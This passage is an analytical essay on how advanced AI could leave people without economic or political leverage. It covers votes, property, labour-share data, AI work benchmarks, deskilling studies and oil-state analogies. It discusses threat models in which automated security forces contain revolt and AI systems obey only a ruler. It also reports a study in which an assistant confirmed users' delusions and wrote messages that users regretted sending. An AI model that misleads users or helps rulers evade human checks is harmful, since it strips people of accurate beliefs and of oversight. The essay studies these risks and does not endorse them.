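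### When AI needs nothing from people

Mohseni attributes to Barnett the argument that an AI that doesn't need people also has less reason to harm them. Slave owners, for example, coerced people for their labour, and an owner of better machines would not have that motive. The exception is again an AI that wants the land and energy people use.

Property law makes a large difference to whether people who no longer work are protected. If AI companies had to buy land at market prices, a farmer who owned some could become rich by selling it, but a tenant on the next farm would face a higher rent. Trammell and Patel estimate that only about 5% of world income goes to owners of natural resources. They think this share may stay low for a long time, but expect it to approach 100% if solar panels and robot factories eventually fill the world.

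Owning a home would not necessarily protect someone. Most of a house's value usually comes from the building or from being near other people, which is why the price of a median American house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. Someone who rented and owned no shares would be worse off. The law could respect everyone's property, as Hanson hoped, and still let a landlord evict that person to make room for a data centre. Any protection would have to come from a government willing to tax landlords or limit what they could do.

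## The view that votes, rights and public resistance will hold

Governments already tax workers to support many people who don't work. Public pensions alone cost the average OECD country about 8% of GDP. Children get schooling, people with severe disabilities get an income and care, and courts protect all of them from theft and violence, whatever they produce. This suggests people could keep their rights in an automated economy without being useful to it, especially if they could still vote and were ready to resist threats to those rights.

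### Why people who don't work get support now

Pensioners are an encouraging example but a hard one to interpret. They paid taxes and contributions while they worked. They also vote in large numbers. In the 2024 US presidential election, about three quarters of citizens aged 65 and over voted, compared with just under half of those aged 18 to 24. Many pensioners have children who work, and nearly every worker expects to grow old. Any of these could explain why governments pay pensions, so it helps to look at groups that have only some of these advantages.

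| Group | Paid in earlier | Votes in large numbers | Has relatives who work | Workers expect to join it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pensioners | Yes | Yes | Usually | Yes |
| Children | No | No | Yes | No |
| People severely disabled from birth | Rarely | Some do | Usually | No, though anyone may become disabled |
| Poor people in other countries | No | No | Rarely | No |

Children get a great deal without paying in or voting, but their parents vote, and educating them is a good investment for a government that taxes work. People with severe disabilities from birth are a better test of whether a government will support people without a financial return, because it will rarely get back what it spends on them.

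A rough comparison of two American programmes suggests that past contributions affect how much disabled people get, but that those who never contributed can still get something. Disabled people who have worked long enough can claim Social Security disability insurance, which paid about $1,580 a month on average in 2025. Those who have worked too little can claim Supplemental Security Income if they are poor. Its maximum federal payment that year was $967 a month, about a quarter below the official poverty line for a single person.

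Poor people in other countries have almost none of these advantages, and rich countries give them little. In 2024, the main donor governments gave about 0.3% of their national income in foreign aid. Donors can also withdraw aid without asking the recipients, as the United States did when it closed its main aid agency in 2025.

Even goodwill this weak could prevent absolute disempowerment if the economy were as productive as in the richest case in Mohseni's table, but people who depended on that goodwill would have no say in how much they received.

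### Whether the same reasons would survive automation

Pensioners have a moral claim based on their past contributions, but they have nothing to withhold, since most public systems have already spent that money on earlier pensioners. The US Supreme Court ruled in 1960 that paying into Social Security does not give workers a property right to benefits, so Congress can change those benefits. Full automation would also produce generations who had never paid in.

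People who expect to grow old have a reason to support care for those who need it, much as they have a reason to buy insurance. The philosopher Lawrence Becker argues that even selfish, hard-bargaining people would agree to provide for disability, because they or people they love will probably need help one day, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability and Justice* (2013). But the value of insurance depends on the risk. Cover is worth about $2,000 to a worker with a 5% chance of losing a $40,000 income, and $4 to an owner of robots with a one in 10,000 chance of ever needing the same support. An AI system that never grew old or fell ill would not have this self-interested reason to agree to provide for others.

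Family ties help people who don't work mainly when their relatives have some influence. In Nazi Germany, doctors killed disabled people whom the regime considered a useless expense. About 70,000 had died in gas chambers by August 1941, when Hitler ordered a halt to the gassings, partly because relatives and church leaders had protested. Doctors kept killing patients with drugs and starvation. The patients had no leverage. The protesters had a little because the regime wanted public support during the war, but a government that needed nobody's support could have ignored them.

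The right to vote might hold up better. A pensioner's vote legally counts the same as a worker's, so an electorate with no jobs would have the same formal power as today's. But a vote has an effect only if officials, police and soldiers act on the result. Today's non-workers rely on other people to do this, and AI might take over many of those people's jobs.

### What others owe people who contribute nothing

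Philosophers have long disagreed about whether people have to be useful, or at least dangerous, for others to owe them justice. In *Of Justice*, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher Hume argued that rules of justice exist only because they are useful. If nature gave everyone more than they could want, nobody would need rules about property. In a famine or after a shipwreck, people may ignore those rules to stay alive. Justice applies in the ordinary situation between these extremes, where goods are limited and people gain from respecting one another's possessions.

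Hume then imagined rational creatures living among people but too weak to resist them or make them regret any mistreatment. He thought people should treat them gently out of humanity but would not owe them justice. The creatures could keep their possessions only as long as people allowed it. He compared their position to that of animals, and added that Europeans had been tempted to see Native Americans the same way and had abandoned even humane treatment of them. His own example therefore suggests that weak people can't count on gentle treatment.

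The weakness of Hume's creatures matters more than their uselessness. His account of justice would still cover unemployed people who could riot, but not hardworking people who could not resist.

The philosopher David Gauthier tied morality more closely to contribution in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He belonged to the contractarian tradition, which bases moral rules on what self-interested people would agree to. In Gauthier's version, people accept limits on their behaviour because cooperation produces more than they could make separately, so those who cannot add to this surplus fall outside the agreement.

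Allen Buchanan attacked this idea in a 1990 article, part of which Farrelly (2004) reprinted in *Contemporary Political Theory*. Buchanan discusses Gauthier's example of purple people and green people, in which morality puts no limits on what the purples do to the greens if the purples have nothing to gain from them, or can get what they want without giving anything back. Gauthier acknowledged that his theory clashes with common beliefs about severely disabled people. He thought old people were an easier case, because they "have paid for their benefits by earlier productive activity".

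On that reasoning, the first people to lose their jobs to AI might keep their claims, as if they had retired early, but any of their grandchildren who had never worked would have none.

Buchanan mainly objects that Gauthier's theory cannot judge the rules that decide who can contribute. Schmidtz (2012), in *The Limits of Reciprocity*, quotes Buchanan's claim that the greatest injustice may be "morally arbitrary exclusion from the class of subjects of justice". A person who cannot walk might do many jobs in a building with ramps and few in a building with only stairs. If someone builds only stairs, it seems perverse to say that the person has no right to complain because they cannot contribute. The same applies when companies and governments build an economy around machines and then find that people have nothing to offer it.

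Schmidtz agrees that a theory of justice should address a society's basic rules. But he puts reciprocity at the core of a just society, and points out that people get much of what they are due from one another and not from those rules. This is a reasonable defence of reciprocity among people who can take part, but it doesn't help much with people who can't.

### Can a social contract include everyone?

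The American philosopher John Rawls tried to keep the idea of an agreement while removing bargaining power from it. In *Contractarianism and cooperation*, Stark (2009) illustrates Rawls's objection with two people, Marty and Mary, who can share $100 if they agree how to divide it. Mary doesn't care much about the money and won't accept less than $75. Marty is desperate, so he takes $25. Both gain, but Rawls would not call the result just, because it reflects Mary's stronger bargaining position.

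Rawls asked instead what rules people would choose if they did not know their own talents or place in society. Someone who might turn out to be Marty has a reason to choose rules that protect him. However, Rawls assumed that everyone covered by the agreement could cooperate fully throughout adult life. He left the treatment of people with severe, permanent disabilities to later legislation. In an economy where hardly anyone could contribute, that exception might cover most of the population.

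Stark thinks the theory can handle this. On her reading, people have claims to justice simply because they are persons, and reciprocity affects only how those who cooperate share the proceeds. The philosopher Sean Aas would include more people in another way, by counting compliance with a society's basic institutions as a contribution, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. People without jobs could then contribute by obeying the law, although a ruler with automated police might place little value on their obedience.

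Cohen (2016), in *Contractarianism and Moral Standing Inegalitarianism*, argues that theories based on mutual advantage are more inclusive than Gauthier suggested and can give all human persons equal standing in some respects. Nussbaum (2004), in *Beyond the social contract*, would drop the requirement of mutual advantage. She describes people as social and needy animals whose dignity does not depend on what they produce. Her 2006 book *Frontiers of Justice* develops this into an argument that every person is entitled to the basic capabilities needed for a decent life.

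Buchanan and Nussbaum have the better case about what others owe people. It is hard to believe that a person could lose the claim not to be robbed or starved because somebody invented a better machine. But even a strong claim protects people only if those with power accept it or others can make them respect it.

### Whether people would fight back

Kulveit told CBS News that states are less likely to be democratic if they don't need their citizens. Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences thinks such forecasts leave out the citizens' response. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, he examines the scenario by Kulveit and colleagues and a similar one by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh. Both describe feedback that makes matters worse, such as companies using their wealth to gain political influence and then more wealth. He argues that they include too little feedback that works the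 other way, in which job losses anger voters, who then force governments to slow automation or share its proceeds.

How people respond depends on what they believe is happening. A sound bank can fail if its customers think it is about to fail and withdraw their money. Jedlička thinks beliefs about AI could have similar effects. Voters may blame AI for layoffs caused by bad management, and their anger will still matter politically. A forecast that people will be disempowered could alarm them enough to prevent that outcome. He uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which expectations about AI change society enough to redirect AI's development, possibly before the technology reaches any dramatic threshold.

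He also expects AI to have defenders. Employees of AI companies, businesses that rely on AI and people attached to AI companions might oppose restrictions on it. Others may react against systems that seem to limit their freedom. Many of the workers now under threat are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than the workers machines displaced in the past. The outcome could differ between the European Union, China and the United States, which have very different laws and institutions.

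Small protests today are poor evidence of what will happen later. A model by the sociologist Mark Granovetter, whose work Jedlička cites, helps explain why. Suppose one person in a crowd of 100 will protest alone, another will join once one person is protesting, a third once two are, and so on. All 100 end up protesting. If the second person waits until two others are protesting, the protest stops at one, even though opinion in the crowd has hardly changed.

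In the same example, surveillance could be very effective because police who find and arrest the one person willing to start can prevent the whole protest without confronting the other 99. Kulveit and colleagues consider revolt but expect automated security forces to contain it. Much therefore depends on whether people resist before governments have such forces.

Jedlička's argument makes a smooth, unopposed decline seem less likely, but it gives little reason to expect that ordinary people would win a conflict. He does not claim that resistance will succeed, and he accepts that protests are still too small to stop the spread of AI and that a failed revolt can strengthen the people it was aimed at. Society might also follow the gradual scenario for years before unrest suddenly interrupts it.

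### Policy myopia

Public anger may also push governments in the wrong direction. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, argues that governments will attend to visible crises while slower and more serious problems grow. Information systems that compete for attention would make this worse by promoting whatever is most upsetting.

Suppose a well-known company replaces 10,000 workers at once. The government sends its best economists to arrange emergency relief, so nobody is left to study how much decision-making ministries have handed to AI. After several such crises, the experts who prefer long-term work leave. The government then relies on AI for more of its analysis and becomes less able to question it. The AI systems keep applying values that people chose years earlier and may no longer hold. People still vote and parliaments still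 pass budgets, but they no longer make the important choices.

In Sahoo's simulation of this process, people's capacity to govern fell past the point of recovery in 15 to 20 years without countermeasures. Providing ways to challenge AI decisions and guaranteeing attention for important issues delayed this to 25 to 35 years but did not prevent it. The simulation's equations assume that each loss of capacity leads to more delegation, so these figures illustrate the argument but are not evidence for it.

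The argument also does not account for how often a visible crisis produces lasting institutions. After the drug thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, the United States passed a law in 1962 requiring companies to prove that new drugs work. That law greatly strengthened the drug regulator, which has kept its powers for decades. Still, Sahoo identifies a weakness in relying on public anger, because people who would notice a mass layoff may never notice a ministry gradually losing the ability to check its own advice.

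### Early opposition to AI

Opposition to AI has taken many forms, with mixed results. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, half of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. Companies kept building more capable systems and people kept using them, despite this change in opinion and the hunger strikes that protesters held outside the offices of Anthropic and Google DeepMind in 2025.

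Hollywood writers went on strike for 148 days in 2023 and won a contract that stops studios from requiring them to use AI or treating AI output as a writer's work. The contract did not settle whether studios could train AI on writers' scripts.

Authors have also used the courts. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a claim that it had downloaded pirated books. But the judge had already ruled that training AI on lawfully bought books was legal, so the case did not give authors a general power to keep their books out of AI training.

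The US Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a measure meant to stop states from regulating AI for years. The vote preserved the states' powers but added no new protection. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

Local opposition can block a project without stopping the company behind it. In August 2025, the city council in Tucson, Arizona, unanimously rejected a plan to bring a large data centre site into the city, after residents objected to its use of water and power. The developer then pursued the project outside the city limits, with a cooling system designed to use much less water.

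### Resistance has to cost someone something

A sceptic could reply that resistance works only while it can harm the interests of those it targets, and most of these cases fit. Studios lost money without writers, Anthropic faced damages that a court could enforce, senators had to face voters, and the Tucson developer wanted the city's consent. The hunger strikers could inflict little beyond bad publicity.

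But only the writers' leverage came from their work. The authors, voters and residents relied on legal powers that they would still have if they lost their jobs. This is the best evidence that people can have influence without being useful. A company cannot avoid a lawsuit by automating its staff, and a city can refuse a building permit even if its residents produce nothing the developer wants.

Votes and rights would remain useful only if someone enforced them against companies and governments that wanted to ignore them. Officials, police and soldiers can still refuse to help a president who defies a court or cancels an election, but AI systems that obeyed only the president would not refuse. AI systems that reliably obeyed the courts could make votes and rights more secure than they are now, but people would have to insist on that design while officials can still refuse orders.

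## How much human work is still needed, and whether reliance on AI erodes skill

Officials can refuse orders and workers can strike only while someone needs them to do the job. In late 2026, employers still pay for a lot of human work. Hours worked in American businesses outside farming rose at an annual rate of 0.1% in the third quarter while output rose at 3.7%, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). Common Dreams' *Just in Time for Holidays, Grim Jobs Report Offers Latest Evidence* reported that unemployment was 4% in November, although employers cut 6,000 jobs that month.

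American workers' share of income is the lowest on record, and AI can now complete a good deal of paid work that it could not a year ago. People may also be getting worse at some of the things AI does for them, which would make them easier to replace.

### The American labour share

American employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Who Is—and Who Isn’t—Getting the Biggest Piece of the Booming Economy*. 2026 will probably be the first year since records began in 1929 that the share is below half. It peaked at about 58% in 1970. The country's income is about $33 trillion a year, so each percentage point is about $330 billion.

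The Bureau of Labor Statistics' narrower measure of workers' share of income stayed between about 62% and 65% for nearly all of the postwar period up to 2000, according to *Why are workers feeling so stressed?* (Los Angeles Times, 2026). It was 63.9% in early 2000, according to *A new low for American workers* (Crosby, 2026), and 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026. More than half of that fall came long before the current AI tools. A chart in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) shows the share mostly between 54% and 57% since 2010. It rose to nearly 59% in 2020, when the pandemic hurt profits, and then began falling again.

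Economists disagree about the causes, and the national figure can fall even if no company replaces any workers. Suppose shops pay 80% of their income to workers and technology companies pay 20%. If technology companies grow from a tenth of the economy to three tenths, the labour share drops from 74% to 62%. Some of this shift has probably happened. Google's parent company, Alphabet, earned about six times as much as Walmart last year with fewer than a tenth as many employees.

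Audoly, Guerin and colleagues (2026), in *The Post‑COVID Decline in the Labor Share*, found that such shifts contributed about as much after the pandemic as in earlier periods, which makes the recent fall look more like an old trend than a new one. The Boston Fed's *Market Power, Technological Change, and the Post-pandemic Labor Share Decline* (2026) compares two other explanations, technological change and increased market power. The decline has spread across many industries, and technological change accounts for some of it. There is less evidence that companies simply gained market power, although new technology may have given them some. Technological change includes much more than AI, so this doesn't show how much AI has contributed.

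Part of the decline in labor's share of income is also an accounting change. Tax changes gave the owners of many law firms, medical practices and similar businesses a reason to take their pay as profit. Owen Zidar and Eric Zwick, whose work economist Jared Bernstein cites in *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?*, attribute about a third of the decline to this.

Marginal Revolution's *The Labor Share Fell. So What?* (2026) points out that even a genuine decline in labor's share of national income need not mean that owners took income from workers. Pay can grow while its share shrinks if national income grows faster.

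The share is falling while unemployment is low, which may be the most relevant fact for workers' leverage. Bernstein notes that before 2000, workers could usually push for higher pay when employers were short of staff. In the Wall Street Journal report that the Hindustan Times republished, Elise Gould of the Economic Policy Institute, a left-leaning think tank, said workers "just don't have leverage to bid up their wages". AI is only one possible reason, since unions have also lost members and companies can buy more from abroad.

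AI could be lowering the labour share without causing unemployment. The economist Loukas Karabarbounis points out that AI can do some tasks that highly paid people used to do. A computer science graduate might still find a job, but one that pays less. Anna Wong of Bloomberg Economics has speculated that AI explains the weak pay growth in November, because pay rises in services and goods industries have diverged. Her guess is reasonable, but one month of wage data is not enough to confirm it.

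### Jobs that AI can partly do

Call centres are one of the clearer cases of falling demand for human work. The workforce data firm Revelio Labs (2026) found in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* that employment was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of chatbots. In the middle-income countries that Revelio studied, half of the workers who left call centres found other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay.

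A 5.3% fall is small for work that chatbots seem well suited to, and it has not happened everywhere. The Philippine industry association told The Straits Times that its contact centres and business process firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025.

AI may be reducing employment among young workers sooner than among experienced ones. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used records from ADP, a large American payroll company. From late 2022 to mid-2025, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI fell 13% relative to less exposed jobs, after allowing for changes at each firm. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. Technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back, which could explain some of the difference. If AI is the main cause, though, employers need fewer beginners and so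 will train fewer people.

### How much paid work AI can finish

Employment changes slowly, so tests of what AI can do may give earlier warning. Mazeika and colleagues (2025) built the *Remote Labor Index* from 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis. An AI agent gets the same instructions and files as the freelancer, and human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the freelancer's.

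In October 2025, the best agent produced passing work on 2.5% of projects. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reported a 41.3% pass rate for Fable 5.2 at high effort. Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had pass rates of about 21%.

AI can be worth trying for a client even if it sometimes fails. Suppose a freelancer charges $200 for a project, an AI attempt costs $20 and checking the result costs $30. Trying AI first costs $50, plus the freelancer's $200 whenever the AI fails.

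| How often AI succeeds | Average cost of trying AI first | Cost of hiring the freelancer |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | $245 | $200 |
| 21% | $208 | $200 |
| 41.3% | $167 | $200 |

For clients, trying AI first becomes cheaper than going straight to a freelancer once AI succeeds more than a quarter of the time. They might therefore barely use AI for years, then switch quickly once it passes that threshold. If AI succeeded on 41.3% of projects, freelancers would lose about two fifths of their projects but keep the rest, and someone would still have to check the AI's work.

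The index leaves out work that depends on ongoing contact with a client or a team, such as tutoring and project management. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, the research group Epoch AI (2026) tested six recent models on tasks from its own work. None of the models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Graded by hand against that standard, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores.

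Two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre, but on research tasks the models tended to reuse existing ideas, keep their first attempt and miss the most important findings.

These results are more consistent than they appear. A client can accept or reject a logo, but a research group has to find and fix the errors in a report before publishing it. Output that scores 82% could save an employee much of the work, and the employer could still need the employee to finish it. The models also preferred their own output to better human work, so Epoch could not safely rely on them to check it.

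Both tests cover work done on a computer, so they provide little evidence about nursing, plumbing or other jobs that involve physical work. An employer might also need fewer people long before AI could do every task alone.

### What AI still needs from people

AI depends on a lot of physical work. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, employed about 84,000 people at the end of 2024. In 2023 it delayed opening its first factory in Arizona because it could not find enough skilled workers to install the equipment, and it sent technicians from Taiwan to help. Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest circuits, and its engineers also install and service them.

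Building a data centre takes far more people than running one. In 2017 the US Chamber of Commerce estimated that a typical data centre employed 1,688 local workers during construction and supported 157 local jobs afterwards. The current building boom has made electricians, plumbers and ironworkers especially valuable. In October 2025 OpenAI told the White House that its US plans for the next five years would require about 20% of the country's existing skilled tradespeople. OpenAI was asking the government to support training, so it had a reason to emphasise the shortage of workers.

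Maintenance of AI systems is already partly automatic. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model in 2024, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. It traced roughly 78% of them to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. Software handled nearly all the interruptions, and staff had to intervene significantly only three times. But people are still needed to replace failed chips and cables and to repair power stations.

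If everyone in this supply chain stopped work, AI would stop too, probably within weeks. In Mohseni's terms, theta is still low. This gives most people little leverage, because an accountant cannot withhold an ASML engineer's work. Builders have a strong position while demand for new data centres is high, but they would lose much of it once construction slowed. Capable robots could weaken both groups' positions.

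### Why people might stop learning

An AI system can replace people because it gets better or because they get worse at the work. Carvalho calls the second possibility a "human productivity collapse" and suggests that the two could reinforce each other.

He gives the example of coding competitions. DeepMind's AlphaCode performed about as well as the median competitor, and AlphaCode 2 beat 85% of competitors in 2023. A student who reads about this has less reason to learn to code. Carvalho suggests that the same system might beat 95% of the next group of students without having improved. Companies would then use it more, it would improve with experience, and even fewer students would learn to code.

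If an AI system beats 85 of 100 students, it could come to beat 95 without improving only if ten of the top 15 quit. It makes no difference to the ranking if the other 85 quit. The top 15 have the most reason to continue, because companies will pay more for the few people who can still do better than AI. But a student cannot know at 16 whether they will be in the top 15, or whether AI will have passed the top 15 by the time they graduate.

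Carvalho also thinks losing one skill can weaken others. Learning one foreign language often makes the next one easier, and economists who never work through proofs may find it harder to come up with good theories. Skills and habits such as punctuality also spread between people. If many people in a neighbourhood lose their jobs, children there see fewer adults with work habits they can copy.

As historical precedents, Carvalho cites the sharp decline in European literacy after the Western Roman Empire fell and the many indigenous societies that lost the ability to maintain their ways of life under colonial rule. Both show that a population can lose skills, but they involved conquest or the breakdown of a state. Carvalho acknowledges that AI currently makes people more productive in several fields, including customer support and software development, so the collapse he describes is a possibility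 rather than something already happening.

Firms face a similar choice when they decide whether to train beginners. Suppose training a junior costs a firm $50,000 more than the junior's work is worth, and a trained senior later brings in $150,000 more than their pay. Training is worthwhile if the firm will need seniors. But if the firm sees a 70% chance that AI will do senior work by then, the expected gain falls to $45,000, which is less than the $50,000 cost, and the firm stops training.

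If AI then turns out worse than expected, the firm will be short of experienced staff, and those who remain can demand higher pay. If AI works, the firm loses little, but a generation has missed the chance to learn skills that gave earlier workers bargaining power.

*Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (Rohde, 2026) describes how a firm could make this mistake without noticing. AI produces plausible work quickly, so managers conclude that it has replaced the skill behind the work and hire fewer beginners. The harm appears later, when something unusual breaks and nobody understands the system well enough to repair it. The paper presents no new data, but it cites an experiment by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI. In that 2025 experiment, experienced programmers took 19% longer on their own large projects when they could use AI, yet believed it had sped them up.

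The tools in that experiment are long out of date, so we can't infer much from it about how fast programmers work today. It is still good evidence that people can misjudge what AI is doing for them. Rohde's warning to firms applies less as AI gets better at repairing what it builds, but that improvement would worsen workers' loss of leverage.

### What happens to skills people stop using

People may also lose skills they already have. Margaret Mitchell, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, told CBS News that people who stop practising a skill become reliant on the AI that does the work for them. If the system fails, there may be nobody who can fix it.

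A hospital whose doctors could no longer work without AI would also have less to fall back on if its supplier raised the price, just as Carvalho's firm does after dismissing its accountants.

Some of the best-known clinical evidence comes from four Polish centres that introduced AI to help doctors spot growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before it was introduced and the three months after. Doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after.

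The doctors were experienced, so a drop of six percentage points would be worrying. However, the study did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for three months. The centres also did many more colonoscopies in the second period, which may have left doctors more rushed. Even with AI's help, doctors found growths in only 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than before the centres introduced AI. A heavier workload or different patients could therefore explain part of the drop.

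Randomised experiments give firmer evidence about learning new skills. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin asked 52 programmers to complete tasks with an unfamiliar software library. Half could use an AI assistant. On a quiz straight afterwards, the AI group averaged 50% and the other group 67%. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance.

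How the programmers used the assistant seemed to matter a lot. Those who asked it to explain ideas did much better on the quiz than those who let it write or fix everything. This comparison is weaker than the main result because the programmers chose how to use the assistant, and the more curious ones might have learned more anyway.

*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which nearly 1,000 high school students in Turkey practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot, a version that gave hints, or no AI. The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48%, but on a later exam without AI, those students scored 17% lower than the group that had practised without it. The version with hints raised practice scores by 127% and largely avoided the harm to exam scores.

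Based on these studies, people probably learn less when AI does the difficult part for them, and better design can probably prevent much of the loss. The studies do not show whether whole professions are losing skill. The two experiments covered short periods of learning, and a worker who learns less about one software library may spend the time learning something more useful.

### How often people let AI decide for them

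Someone can keep all their skills and still let AI make their decisions. *Who's in Charge?*, published in January 2026, looks for this in conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant. Two of its four authors worked at Anthropic.

*Who's in Charge?* defines people as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments are not really their own, or their actions go against their values. By this definition, losing a skill is not disempowering in itself, since a sailor who relies on GPS and forgets how to navigate by the stars can still go where they want.

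The researchers could rarely tell from a transcript what someone values deeply, so they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. A conversation has severe potential if, for example, the AI confirms a user's delusion about a government plot, or the user lets it make decisions in many parts of their life.

The researchers analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations from one week in December 2025. One AI model filtered out clearly irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. More than 95% of the stronger model's ratings were within one level of a human's rating. That is a lenient test on a four-level scale, since a model that rated every conversation "mild" would fail only on severe cases.

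Severe potential for distorted beliefs was the most common severe problem, appearing in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, an assistant with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of them daily. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but in under 1% of conversations about software, which made up around 40% of the total.

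The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm. In 0.048% of conversations, users appeared to have adopted false beliefs, and some had acted on them by ending relationships or confronting supposed conspirators. In another 0.018%, users had done something with the AI's help that seemed to go against their values. Some had sent partners or relatives messages the AI had written and regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". The true rates are probably higher, since many people would never return to the conversation to report what happened.

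In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential received a larger share of positive ratings than average. Ratings stayed high when users had adopted false beliefs but were well below average when users showed signs of having acted against their own values. A company that relied on ratings would therefore get little warning that its assistant was misleading people.

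Such conversations became more common in the rated data between late 2024 and late 2025, but the cause is unclear. As AI makes fewer basic mistakes, people may leave fewer complaints about those mistakes, which would make personal conversations a larger share of the rated data.

The data are limited as evidence about society because they cover only one company's assistant. They treat each conversation separately, so they cannot show whether someone becomes more dependent over months. They also don't measure whether employers or governments need people, and a programmer could think entirely for themselves while using AI and still lose their job to it.

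### Signs that dependence is ending

The available signs of how much economies need people currently point in different directions.

| Measure | Latest reading | What would suggest that dependence was ending |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of paid work | Almost flat in the US in the third quarter of 2026, while output grew | A long fall that people did not choose, while output kept growing |
| US labour share | 49.6% of gross domestic income, a record low | A continued fall after correcting for owners' pay and shifts between industries |
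| Jobs exposed to AI | Call centre employment 5.3% below its peak; fewer young workers in exposed American jobs by mid-2025 | Large losses among experienced workers who cannot find similar pay elsewhere |
| Remote Labor Index | 41.3%, up from 2.5% in about a year | A rate near 100%, at less than a freelancer's price |
| Work to an employer's standard | No task passed at Epoch AI | Most tasks passed, with no person checking them |
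| Physical work behind AI | Shortages of skilled tradespeople | Robots that build and repair data centres and power stations |

The Remote Labor Index is changing fastest, but it measures what AI could do, not how much human work employers have stopped needing. The labour share has the longest record and is the hardest to interpret. Hours of work may be the most useful simple check, because accounting or a few very profitable companies could not easily explain a large fall. But people could still work as many hours as ever in jobs that employers could easily automate.

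A more direct test would be to measure how much output falls when people stop working. If a strike once cut a port's traffic by 80% and a similar strike ten years later cut it by 10%, the port would need its workers much less, even if it still employed most of them. A hospital could test how much its doctors depend on AI by switching it off for a day and comparing how many illnesses they found with and without it.

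## Whether governments neglect citizens whose taxes they do not need

No country has yet stopped needing its people's work, but some governments have needed very little tax money from their citizens. Oil states are the closest existing case, and Drago and Laine based their idea of an "intelligence curse" on them. Some oil states give their citizens free healthcare and secure jobs, while others have left most people in deep poverty.

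### Two opposite predictions

Hossein Mahdavy gave the term "rentier state" its current meaning in a 1970 study of Iran, where he used it for a state that receives large payments, or rents, from abroad. Ross (2001) explains in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* that Hazem Beblawi later narrowed the definition to states that receive this money directly and where only a few people are involved in producing it, while everyone else helps to distribute or spend it. Oil fits this definition well, but coffee and cotton do not, because they take many people to grow and mostly earn money for private owners.

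Hazem Beblawi and Giacomo Luciani, who edited an influential 1987 book on rentier states, expected rulers to spend oil money to keep people content. A government can provide schools, clinics and jobs while charging little or no tax, and people who pay no tax may be less inclined to demand a say in government.

Other researchers have built formal models that instead predict that rulers who live on oil will neglect their citizens. Eibl and Hertog (2023), in *From Rents to Welfare*, draw two reasons from this work. Such a ruler gains little from a healthy and educated workforce, and educated people may be better at organising against the ruler.

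The public has little power in both predictions, but people live well in only one. This is the difference between relative and absolute disempowerment.

Most citizens of the small Gulf monarchies live well. In Qatar, nearly nine in ten residents are foreigners, and they do most of the work. Qatari citizens get free schooling and healthcare and often a government job, although the economy could manage without most of their labour. The foreigners have far fewer rights, even though the economy could not manage without them as a group. Employers can replace any one of them, and the state can send them home. Qataris have gained much more from citizenship than the foreigners have from being needed.

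Gulf citizens live comfortably but do not have secure political power. Kuwait has had an elected parliament since 1963, but its emirs have suspended it three times, most recently in 2024.

### Oil and democracy

Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 on a democracy scale from 0 to 10. He controlled for income, the Muslim share of the population, OECD membership and how democratic each country had been five years earlier. He estimated that relying on oil exports as heavily as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait did in 1995 lowered a country's score by about 1.5 points.

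The effect was larger in poor countries. Suppose a country of 20 million people discovers enough oil to export $10 billion worth a year. Ross's model predicts that the country will lose 0.93 points over five years if its average income was $800 before the discovery, but only 0.16 points if it was $8,000.

Taxes seemed to explain part of the link between oil and weaker democracy. Governments that relied more on taxing income, profits and sales were more democratic, and allowing for these taxes reduced the estimated effect of oil by 17%. But the link between taxes and democracy faded within two or three years. Oil exporters also spent more on their armed forces, but did not employ a larger share of their workers as soldiers.

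Ross measured oil exports as a share of the economy, which makes cause and effect hard to separate. If two countries each export $10 billion of oil, but one has a $100 billion economy and the other a $20 billion economy, the second relies on oil five times as much by this measure. But its economy may be small because it has long had a bad government. In that case, bad government caused the reliance on oil rather than the reverse.

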